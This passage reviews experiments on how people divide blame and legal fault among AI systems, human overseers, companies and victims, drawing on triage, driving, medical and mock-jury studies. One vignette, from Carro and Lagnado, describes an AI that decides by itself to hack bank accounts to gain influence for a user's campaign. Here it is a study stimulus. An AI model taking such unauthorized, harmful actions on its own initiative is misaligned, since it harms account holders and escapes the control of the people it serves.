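If that were the whole explanation, people should be lenient towards an automated vehicle that obeys the law when breaking it would have helped. The researchers predicted this in a further experiment with 171 people, but participants again blamed the automated vehicle more than the human. Perhaps people expect a machine both to obey the law and to find a way out of trouble. Or they may be harsher on automated vehicles whatever the vehicles do.

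Expectations about ability can also favour the machine, as they apparently did in the bus incident in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues.

Different standards cannot explain every difference in blame, however. Stuart and Kneer's participants thought the robot's decision was about as wrong as the human's, so they probably judged both by much the same standard, but they blamed the robot less when harm followed. People's doubts about whether a robot can deserve blame also seem to reduce how much they blame it.

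The objection also makes the rule-based view hard to test. If its defenders can explain any difference in blame by a difference in expectations, no result could count against it. In a fair test, one group would first say how well a nurse and a triage AI should each perform. A second group would then judge a nurse and an AI that had fallen equally far below those standards. If the second group still blamed one more than the other, the kind of agent would affect blame in its own right.

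## Harm by acting and harm by failing to act

The AI ranked the man with chest pain too low, and the emergency department nurse left its ranking unchanged. People usually judge harm caused by failing to act less severely than the same harm caused by acting, a tendency called omission bias. If they judge the nurse this way, they should blame her less than the AI. But people blamed Robyn, the driver who failed to take over, far more than the car, and they blamed humans more than machines when both had made a mistake.

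One explanation is that the overseer's job takes the leniency away. The argument has three premises:

1. People blame someone less for a harmful omission than for an equally harmful act.
2. They do not make this allowance when the person had a duty to act.
3. An overseer has a duty to act when the machine makes a mistake.

If all three are true, people should blame an overseer who lets an error through as much as if she had caused the same harm by acting.

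### The tennis player and the salad dressing

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) provides the classic evidence for the first premise. In one of its stories, John West, the best player at his tennis club, has dinner at the club with the professional Ivan Lendl the night before they play each other in the final of a tournament. John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one version John recommends the dressing, and in another Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Ivan gets a stomach ache in both versions.

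John wants Ivan to be ill in both versions and could easily prevent it. Participants still often rated harmful omissions like John's silence as less immoral than harmful acts. Those who did also tended to think that omissions do not cause outcomes.

The original participants read the versions side by side, and critics doubted that the effect would appear without this comparison. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore gave each of 313 Americans only one version. They preregistered the study and included a second story from the original, in which Ellen sees a car accident and protects the guilty driver, who lives in her town, by either lying to the police or telling them nothing.

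Participants rated the act as more immoral than the omission in both stories (*d* = 0.45 for John and 0.47 for Ellen). A *d* of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen rating of the act would be harsher than a randomly chosen one of the omission about 62% of the time. Imagining themselves as jurors, participants also awarded the victim more money when the harm came from an act.

A preregistered meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples found an average omission bias of 0.45 on a scale similar to *d*, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, so the average could be quite small or fairly large. The bias is stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in people's own decisions about whether to act. There is some sign that studies with weak results were less likely to be published, but the effect remained after most corrections for this publication bias.

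The first premise is therefore fairly secure for people like John and Ellen, who wanted the harm. It may be less secure for the nurse, who did not want the man to die. Jamison and colleagues' participants thought that the characters who stayed silent had intended the harm less (*d* = 0.28 and 0.58), although John's thoughts were the same in every version. Some of the leniency may come from this doubt about intent, which cannot help the nurse much because nobody suspects her of intending the death.

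Doubts about causation could help the nurse more than John, because people can point to the AI as the source of the ranking she left unchanged. When John stays silent, the only other obvious cause of Ivan's stomach ache is Ivan's own order.

### Duties to act

A lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown will get more blame than a sunbather who does the same. According to the path model, this is because only the lifeguard had a clear obligation to go in. There is less experimental evidence on such duties than one might expect.

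Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions*, varied the relationship between the person who caused harm and the victim, such as whether they were friends or strangers, or whether one was the other's superior. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) cite these experiments to support the view that people hold authorities more responsible than those below them, because each role has its own norms. But they also complain that researchers had not systematically tested how roles change moral judgements. The meta-analysis found some indication that a person's role affects the size of omission bias, but it had too few studies to settle the question.

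Even strong evidence that people blame the lifeguard more than the sunbather would show only that a duty increases blame for an omission. It would not establish the second premise, which is that people blame an omission as much as an act when there is a duty. Testing that premise would require comparing how much people blame a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown with how much they blame a lifeguard who drowns one.

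If both lifeguards want the swimmer dead, many people would probably still think that holding someone under is worse than letting them drown. The gap seems much narrower when both are careless. Suppose one lifeguard looks at his phone while a child goes under, and another runs over a child with the rescue boat because he isn't looking. It is hard to say which deserves more blame. Since most oversight failures are careless rather than deliberate, the second premise may well hold for overseers, but that rests on an intuition about two lifeguards, not on an experimental result.

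### Robots that do nothing

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) compared how people judge acts and omissions by humans and robots. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, they gave 316 people a version of the trolley dilemma. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot is inspecting the railway in a coal mine when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless the repairman or robot switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one other miner.

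People expected the robot, more than the human, to make the sacrifice, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Scheutz and Malle) gives the average blame ratings from the 2015 research. The table compares them with results from two later papers that used similar stories, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) and *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021). Blame is rated from 0 to 100.

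| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, with a picture | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
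| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

The human always got less blame for doing nothing than for acting, even though doing nothing led to four deaths instead of one. The robot got much less of this leniency, and sometimes none. In the 2015 research, doing nothing reduced the human's blame by 48 points and the robot's by only 11.

Two later papers describe the 2015 result differently, and neither description fits the averages. The 2016 paper states that people blamed robots more for inaction than for action. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) states that people blamed the robot equally for both, and no more than the human. On average, the robot got more blame for acting (40) than for doing nothing (29), and it got much more blame for doing nothing than the human did (12).

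The effect is also fragile. In the first 2016 experiment, with 633 people, it appeared only when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot. People judged a humanoid robot and an "AI" that watched the mine through cameras much as they judged the human. The second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the effect. It appeared again in the third, with 423 people, though only weakly for the robot with a picture. A triage program is more like the AI that watched the mine than like a repair robot, so these results may not apply to it.

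The story's wording also matters. The effect vanished in the first 2016 experiment when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner". Scheutz and Malle found no effect among 199 people when they stressed in their story that hitting the one miner was what would slow the train. Their participants' blame ratings averaged about 42 for acting and 22 for doing nothing, whether the agent was a human or a robot.

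In the 2016 experiments, most of the difference came from how people judged acting. The robot got about 4 to 7 points more blame than the human for doing nothing, but 16 to 27 points less for acting. These averages include the 23% to 36% of participants who refused to blame a machine, many of whom set the slider to zero. Komatsu and colleagues left such people out. In their second experiment, with 712 Japanese and 422 American participants, the robot and the human got almost the same blame for acting, and the robot got about 9 points more than the human for doing nothing.

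The extra blame for the robot's inaction was clearer in Japan (*d* = 0.42) than in the United States (*d* = 0.24), where it could have been due to chance. But among people who had said that intervening was permissible and then learned that the agent had done nothing, the extra blame was just under 17 points in both countries.

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find the human's decision easier to imagine and justify. Most of us can picture a man who cannot bring himself to send a train into a colleague. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) gives another explanation, citing more than 80 experiments whose researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. This can only be part of the answer, because someone who judged the robot only by outcomes would always blame it more for letting four people die than for killing one,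 but in half of the table's rows the robot got more blame for killing one.

Sundvall and colleagues, like Komatsu and colleagues, also point out that when a robot does nothing, people may wonder why anyone gave it the job. This is close to the second premise. A repair robot exists to do a task, so people may see its inaction as a failure to do its job. For the same reason, people might be less lenient toward the nurse checking the rankings.

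But the repairman had the same job as the robot, and people were still lenient when he did nothing. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a relevant job is enough to remove the leniency, because his job was to inspect the railway, and nobody had told him to choose who should die. He could also save the four miners only by killing someone. The nurse could have corrected the ranking with little burden on anyone, so she has much less of an excuse.

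### Rescues in which both choices are acts

In the mine scenario, a robot that does nothing also saves fewer people than it could. People who blame it may want robots to save as many people as possible, or they may be less tolerant of robots that do nothing. Sundvall and colleagues separated these explanations in eight experiments with 3,752 people by removing the option of doing nothing.

In the original version of the story, two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the sea. A lifeguard, either human or robot, has time to rescue the fisherman or the two motorboaters, but not all three. Rescuing the motorboaters saves more lives but leaves the innocent fisherman to drown.

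Participants in the first experiment judged the robot more negatively for saving the two motorboaters than for saving the fisherman, but they did not judge the human this way. The preference for a robot that saved the innocent man also appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. When the victims were equally innocent or equally at fault, people instead thought better of the robot for saving two.

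People therefore seem to hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the story, rather than simply expecting them to save the most lives. Judgements of the human and the robot differed most when they broke that norm. Some of the extra blame for the robot in the mine may come from these stricter standards, which apply to acts as well as omissions, so the robot studies are rather weak evidence about how a duty affects omission bias in humans.

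### Whether overseers have such a duty

The hospital put the nurse there to check the rankings, which supports the third premise, but a duty to check them doesn't require her to prevent every error. Suppose her instructions are to overrule the AI when it is clearly wrong, and the man's symptoms were ambiguous. She could then do her job properly and still let a fatal mistake through. The argument therefore covers only the errors that her role required her to catch, and people who read about the death may not know which errors those were.

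It is also unclear whether her lapse is an omission. If she is on the loop, she just leaves the ranking in effect, but if she is in the loop, she approves it by pressing a button, which is an act. She could have the same screen, information and ten seconds in both cases.

If people are lenient toward overseers' omissions, they should blame the nurse less for failing to stop the ranking than for approving it. If her duty removes that leniency, they should blame her about as much in both cases. None of the experiments on overseers described so far isolates this comparison. Robyn never took over wrongly, and in Awad and colleagues' crashes only the missed interventions had two drivers at fault, so the effect of omission can't be separated from that of shared fault.

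A direct test would need four versions of the emergency department story, varying whether the nurse is assigned to check the rankings or just happens to walk past the screen, and whether she leaves a wrong ranking in place or changes a correct one by mistake. If the argument is right, people should blame the passing nurse much less for leaving the wrong ranking than for changing the correct one, but blame the assigned nurse about equally for both.

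The order in which people judge the human and the machine may also matter. Scheutz and Malle asked participants about both, and 14% thought the human was wrong to do nothing when they judged him first, compared with 35% when they had just judged a robot in the same situation. Scheutz and Malle speculate that considering the robot raised people's expectations of the human. Cases involving an overseer always involve a machine too, so people might be less forgiving of her inaction than of the same inaction by someone working alone. However, nobody in the mine scenario was supervising anyone, and participants were judging wrongness, not blame.

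### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Doctors who use AI can err by accepting its advice when it is wrong or overriding it when it is right. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential American jurors judge each mistake. The researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 adults and kept 1,356 after excluding people for reasons such as failed comprehension checks.

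Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system the hospital routinely uses recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose. The treatment always harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means the doctor is less likely to be liable.

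*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors, surveyed in 2023 and 2024.

| The doctor's mistake | Dose given | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
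| Accepted wrong advice | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Overrode correct advice | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Overrode correct advice | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the German doctors' second rating as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

The fairest comparison in the table is between doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose was rated 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 3.87. Agreeing with the AI therefore added 1.22 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose rather than the unusual one added 0.68, whether or not the doctor had followed the AI.

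These results seem to contradict the argument about duty. A doctor plainly has a duty to check a cancer patient's dose, yet people were more lenient toward the doctor who let the AI's mistake through than toward the one who intervened wrongly.

However, the doctor prescribed a harmful dose in every version, so accepting the advice was not really an omission. The leniency may instead come from what people infer from the AI's advice. If a hospital's approved system recommended the same dose, people can more easily believe that a reasonable doctor could have chosen it. A doctor who overrides correct advice has also ignored a warning that a doctor who accepts wrong advice may not have had. On the path model, the doctor who was warned deserves more blame because they were better able to prevent the harm.

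Repeating the experiment with a human colleague as the adviser would help show whether the leniency has anything to do with AI. The experiment also had no doctor who worked without advice, so it cannot show whether using AI makes a doctor safer from lawsuits overall. How AI fits into the doctor's workflow may also matter, since it affects mock jurors' views of liability, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

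The advantage of agreeing with the AI was smaller in the newer surveys. Among Americans, it fell from 1.22 points to 0.42. Among the German public, it was 0.30 for the standard dose and 0.07 for the unusual one. The German doctors' ratings suggest a larger advantage for the unusual dose (0.76) than for the standard dose (0.24), but these figures are uncertain because there were only 248 doctors.

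Even a small advantage could influence a doctor who is unsure. Suppose the doctor wants only to avoid criticism, a wrong decision always harms the patient, and the cost of being wrong is the distance between the jurors' rating and a perfect 7. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong. Overriding it is then the safer choice for the doctor when:

(1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong override < *p* × cost of wrongly accepting

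With the 2020 ratings, a doctor loses 3.13 points for wrongly overriding a recommendation for the standard dose and 1.23 for wrongly accepting it. To minimize the expected loss, the doctor should override it only if the AI is at least 72% likely to be wrong. At 60%, the patient would be better off if the doctor overrode the AI, but the doctor would be safer accepting its advice. For a recommendation of the unusual dose, the threshold is 56%. With the 2023 American ratings, the two thresholds fall to 59% and 52%, close to the 50% at which the doctor's interests and the patient's would coincide.

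## How the degree of human control changes who is blamed

The nurse in the emergency department has two kinds of control over the triage AI. Her nominal control is what the hospital's rules and software allow her to do, such as changing a ranking. Her effective control is her realistic chance of noticing and correcting a particular mistake in time. If she has ten seconds per patient, she may have almost no effective control despite having plenty of nominal control.

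In experiments that vary the human's control, people respond strongly to whether someone could step in at all, but much less to whether stepping in could have worked. Under the path model, the second factor should matter more, because people should not blame the nurse for an unintended death she could not have prevented.

### In the loop or on it

*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, reports two experiments with the triage story. In the first, 260 people read that the nurse was in, on or out of the loop, then rated how morally responsible the AI, the nurse, the IT staff and the hospital board were.

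People held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve the rankings or could only step in and change them. Taking her out of the loop made a large difference (*d* above 1.39). The abstract's text doesn't give the direction of this difference, though it would be strange if people held her more responsible for a system that nobody controlled. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. If the nurse's rating did fall, a randomly chosen rating of her with either form of control would be higher than one of her without control at least 84% of the time.

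Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed, probably upwards, when the nurse was out of the loop (*d* above 0.73). In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, everyone else whom the law might hold liable for the AI was assigned more responsibility when the AI was autonomous. The triage AI's rating hardly changed, so people seem to have looked for another human to hold responsible.

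The nurses in and on the loop received similar ratings even though only the nurse in the loop has to approve the wrong ranking, so the experiment showed little sign of omission bias. If the three groups were about equal in size, it had a better than 80% chance of detecting an omission bias of average size. This supports the argument that a duty to intervene removes the usual leniency toward omissions, although the experiment had no bystander without that duty for comparison.

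People may also be right to treat a human in the loop and a human on the loop alike. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that this distinction is a poor guide to how much control the human has in practice. A nurse on the loop with five minutes per patient has far more actual control than a nurse in the loop with ten seconds.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had designed the system. It used two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set for "meaningful human control":

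- *Tracking*: the system reliably responds to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, such as a patient's chest pain.
- *Tracing*: at least one person behind the system's behaviour understands its abilities, limits and likely effects.

When the system failed these conditions, the IT staff and the board got more of the blame, but the nurse got no less. The abstract calls the effect on these two groups "pronounced", which seems overstated, since the design explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. It explained less than 0.1% for the nurse.

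It is debatable whether poor design should have reduced the blame she received. An AI that ignores chest pain makes more mistakes, but they may be easier to spot. But if nobody at the hospital understood the system's limits, nobody could have told her when to distrust it.

### Machines that do more by themselves

If blame depended on effective control, people would blame humans less as machines do more by themselves. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) tested this with a story about a military raid. An officer orders a technical operator to send in an armed humanoid robot. The robot fires its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and a girl later dies of her wounds. Half of the 282 participants read about a more sophisticated robot, with better sensors and less human oversight.

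| Average blame, 1 to 7 | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

People blamed the more sophisticated robot more, but they did not blame the humans significantly less. The study could have missed a drop of a few tenths of a point for the operator. The officer's steady rating is easy to defend, because the officer chose to send an armed robot into a building in both versions. The operator was following an order and had less control over what the more sophisticated robot did, so the operator's rating is harder to defend.

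In one experiment, 145 people read about accidents such as a metal rod impaling a factory worker's shoulder. Participants blamed the equipment 0.29 points more on a seven-point scale when it was called an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine". Blame for the safety manager stayed the same, which is less surprising, because the label did not change what the manager could have done.

Carro and Lagnado varied autonomy more widely in their story about hacked bank accounts. In the low-autonomy version, the user orders the hacking. In the medium version, he asks only for money. In the high-autonomy version, he tells the AI only that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI decides for itself that money would bring it influence and hacks the accounts.

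| AI's autonomy | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87 | 47 |
| Medium | 50 | 74 |
| High | 49 | 73 |

The user received much less blame at medium autonomy than at low autonomy, but his intentions changed along with his control. He is a criminal in the first version and merely careless in the second. The step from medium to high autonomy is a better test of control, because he means no harm in either version and goes from setting the AI's goal to setting nothing. His blame did not fall. With just over 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a drop of 10 or 15 points, but a rating of 49 is still high for someone who only mentioned his plans to a chatbot.

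Blame for the user could also change even when his control stayed the same. In another version, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user again asked only for money, but his blame fell from 50 to 28. Perhaps the longer description of the AI made his request seem a smaller part of the story.

### The manual mode

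Research on cars suggests that when people assign blame, they consider whether the driver had some means of taking over. According to Beckers and colleagues, when a self-driving car has no steering wheel, pedals or override button, people shift responsibility from the driver to the car or its manufacturer. When the driver can override the automation, people hold the driver about as responsible as someone driving an ordinary car.

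Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that a manual mode, which lets a person take control from the AI, increased how much that person was blamed for the AI's mistakes, even when they lacked the time or ability to use it.

*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes experiments on how the degree of human control changes who is blamed. In one, 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half of the participants read that the car could only drive itself. The others read that it also had a manual mode but that the owner had chosen the autonomous one. The second group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable. The same pattern appeared with a surgical robot that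 cut an artery, an AI that missed a tumour on a scan, and a program that lost a widow's savings.

Even when the system had a manual mode, participants held the manufacturer, or the hospital in some of the medical stories, more liable than the person using the system. By contrast, they held Robyn, the driver who failed to take over, far more responsible than the manufacturer, probably because her car needed a supervisor and the car of 2035 did not. Having the option to take over adds some blame, though a duty to do so seems to add much more.

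In the last experiment, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, they saw the human as more of a cause of the accident and thought more about how the human could have prevented it. They blamed the human even when they knew the AI was less likely than a person to make mistakes.

De Freitas and colleagues describe people imagining a driver who takes the wheel and avoids the crash. This comparison leads people to blame the company more if the car has no manual mode, and the passenger more if it has one.

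Arnestad and colleagues compare their result with *actio libera in causa*, the legal principle that people answer for offences that follow from a situation they freely put themselves in, as a drunk driver does. But the comparison does not work well for the owner of the autonomous car. The drunk driver made a crash more likely by driving, whereas the owner made one less likely by letting the car drive. If the automation crashes half as often as a human driver, it is hard to see what the owner did wrong by using it, even if a crash followed.

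People still want a manual mode, even though having one brings them more of the blame. When Arnestad and colleagues offered 97 Americans a choice between two autonomous cars, most preferred the one with a manual mode, although it cost 10% more and the automation drove better than a human would.

### Measuring what the human contributed

Researchers can compare people's impressions of control with a measure of what the human contributed. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, use this formula:

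human contribution = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is what the person does, Y is what the machine recommends, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's recommendation. The result is 0 if the person always follows the machine's recommendations and 1 if the person's choices are unrelated to them.

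Suppose the nurse and the AI each classify half of the patients as urgent. Her contribution is 0.47 if she agrees with the AI on 90% of patients, and 0.08 if she agrees on 99%.

Douer and Meyer tested 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair inspected simulated factory items and decided which were defective, with help from an alert system, while the other watched. Each pair worked with two systems, one about as good at spotting defects as the student and one much more accurate.

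| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution if the student made the best use of the system | 69% | 12% |
| Average contribution in practice | 81% | 49% |
| Students' rating of their own contribution, 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of it, 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Douer and Meyer warn that outside observers may overestimate what users contribute, and so blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system. Their experiment only modestly supports this. Observers saw less difference between the two systems than the students who used them did. But with the better system, the two groups' ratings were only 0.6 points apart, and Douer and Meyer describe them as similar. The observers may also have been right, since the students interfered with the better system far more than they should have.

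An earlier study by the same researchers in a factory control room provides stronger evidence. Managers there held the operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the operators' measured contributions justified. This is more worrying than a disagreement between students because a manager can discipline an operator.

The formula does not measure who deserves blame. A nurse who approves every ranking without checking it contributes nothing by this formula, but she may have had plenty of time to check. A low contribution excuses her only if she could not have contributed more, or if contributing more would have made things worse.

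Overruling the better alert system would often have made things worse. When that system indicated that an item was intact, it was right 91% of the time. A student who accepted almost all of these items would have let some defects through, but one who overruled the system more often would have thrown away many good items. Similarly, a nurse can follow the best available strategy and still approve a ranking that leads to a patient's death. People who read only about that patient will find it hard to see that the nurse's strategy was the best available.

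### Watching a machine that is usually right

Overseers often fail even when they try to watch closely. Beckers and colleagues review research showing that people struggle to stay alert while supervising automation, sometimes even for short periods. Highly trained pilots have the same problem with autopilots. A driver whose attention has lapsed needs time to work out what is happening on the road, and may not have enough in an emergency.

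The editorial *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* notes that long use of automation can also erode the skills people need to take over from it. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, adds that people can feel less responsible for a task when they share it with an automated system, much as they do when they share it with a colleague.

Making an AI more accurate can make its remaining mistakes harder for a person to catch. If a triage AI makes one serious mistake per 1,000 patients and the nurse overseeing it sees 60 patients a shift, she will meet a serious mistake about once in 17 shifts. If the hospital reduces the rate to one per 10,000, she will meet one about once in 167 shifts, which could be most of a year's work. Fewer patients will be in danger, but she will have less practice at spotting mistakes and less reason to expect them.

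People seem to treat a lapse of attention as a further reason for blame. In Beckers and colleagues' experiment, participants held a distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsible than an attentive one, even though they recognized that the distracted Robyn was less able to take over. This makes sense if Robyn chose to read the news, but research on supervision gives us reason to expect most drivers' minds to wander.

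People may be more sensitive to ability when they judge themselves. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) used a mushroom-picking game in which an AI misclassified mushrooms. As the path model predicts, blame for each party depended on its perceived obligation and capacity to prevent the mistake. Participants' blame for themselves was linked to their ability to recognise a wrong classification.

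The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* varied how many choices human overseers had. Whenever the simulated drone got into trouble, the screen listed six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI either left all six available or blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the available actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with more options. Having two options rather than six made no detectable difference. A person who can only accept or reject the AI's single suggestion is still in the loop by the usual definition, but the participants in that position apparently did not feel they had made much of a decision.

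Their sense of responsibility did not closely track effective control either. In the last round, every action crashed the drone, yet people with at least two options felt more responsible than people with one. This was a natural mistake, because the earlier rounds had given them real choices and they had no way of knowing that all the options were now useless. An outsider who learns that the nurse had several buttons to press could easily make the same mistake.

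### An override that comes too late

Suppose a car warns its driver two seconds before a crash, but the driver needs five seconds to understand the danger. The steering wheel gives the driver nominal control but no effective control. The experiments on Robyn and the manual mode both suggest that people would blame this driver more than a passenger in a car without a steering wheel, although neither could have prevented the crash.

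One could reasonably defend this by pointing to an earlier choice when an owner bought the car despite clear warnings, but the nurse did not choose the triage AI or decide how many patients she would see per hour.

Another defence, that blame keeps overseers careful, holds only where more care would help. Blaming the nurse will not give her more than ten seconds per patient, and it may lead her to overrule the AI more often without better reason. The students with the better alert system already interfered too much, even without the threat of being blamed for a death.

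In experiments by Arnestad and colleagues, adding a manual mode made people hold the manufacturer less liable, whether or not the human could have used it in time. A company could therefore unintentionally create a moral crumple zone by giving its customers the override they ask for.

Nominal control is also much easier to establish after an accident than a lack of real control. The hospital can point to one line in a manual to show that the nurse was allowed to change the ranking. To show that she had no realistic chance of changing it, someone has to find out how many patients she had, what was on her screen and how often the AI had been right before. That can take months, and by then many people will already have decided that she should have changed the ranking.

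## From blame to legal fault

If the family of the man with chest pain sues, a jury may have to turn its blame into legal fault, the share of responsibility for a harm that a court assigns to a person or company. The triage AI cannot be a defendant, so jurors who blame it must assign that blame to someone else, and their choice affects how much money the family gets.

### Where the AI's share goes

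Nguyen and colleagues tested this with their 199 mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, which produced 398 records. The stories concerned a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript and a business's deleted data. Each story had a victim, a user who had prompted the AI and a company that had deployed it. The experiment had three phases:

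1. Jurors divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI.
2. They learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and divided the points again among the other three.
3. They learned some of the rules that turn fault into money, saw on a live calculator what each party would pay, and could revise their shares.

Of the 190 jurors in the first phase who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. They did so mostly when the company had also contributed to the harm. Jurors gave the AI a share of the fault in nearly 40% of the records about the manuscript and the deleted data, but in only about 12% of those about the kidnapping and the weight-loss plan, where the company played no part.

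Three jurors who gave identical answers about the manuscript in the first phase went three different ways in the second.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, second phase | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, second phase | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Juror C raised the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's.

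Someone who thinks a company should be held responsible for everything its AI does will object to both B and C. By that standard, some of the AI's share shifted to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 records that blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31 records, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Someone who accepts B's proportional scaling will object only to C, which lowers the count to 26 of 95 records (27%). This count excludes two records that put all the fault on the AI, because they had no other share to scale up.

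The higher figure probably overstates the problem. About a quarter of the records that blamed the AI came from the two stories in which the company had not contributed to the harm, so jurors had less reason to assign the AI's share to the company. The study also had no group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still included. Some of the change may be the normal variation in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice, although Nguyen and colleagues ignored the smallest changes.

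### What the move costs a victim

Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury wants to assign 10% of the fault to the victim, 50% to the company, 20% to the user and 20% to the AI. The jury has to assign the AI's 20% elsewhere. Comparative negligence reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if one has no money, the victim doesn't recover that share.

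| Who takes the AI's 20 points | Final shares (victim / company / user) | Victim gets if both can pay | Victim gets if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes all 20 | 10 / 70 / 20 | $90,000 | $70,000 |
| The victim takes 10, the company 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| The user takes 10, the company 10 | 10 / 60 / 30 | $90,000 | $60,000 |

Some American states have harsher rules, under which a small shift in fault can eliminate the victim's payment. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing. Other states bar victims who have at least half of the fault. There, a victim with 45% of the fault and $100,000 in damages would get $55,000, but would get nothing if a juror moved five percentage points of fault from the AI to the victim.

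### Making one defendant pay for all

Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception for generative AI. Companies and users who deploy or use it without reasonable care would face joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. In the table's last row, the victim could then collect $90,000 from the company even if the user had no money. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic spills. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, also allows joint and several liability when two or more businesses are liable for the same damage.

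The exception would not help a victim who had personally borne the AI's share. In the middle row, the company would owe at most $80,000. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and concede that the rule could burden small AI companies.

It can also produce lopsided results. In one of their examples, a wealthy defendant is 1% at fault, a poorer one is 98% at fault and the victim is 1% at fault. The wealthy defendant may have to pay $99,000. The rule can be defended on the ground that, if the poorer defendant cannot pay, the alternative is to leave the loss with a victim who did no more wrong than the wealthy defendant. Under a compromise that some American laws already use, the remaining parties split the unpaid share in proportion to their fault. The victim in the last row of the table would then get about $86,000.

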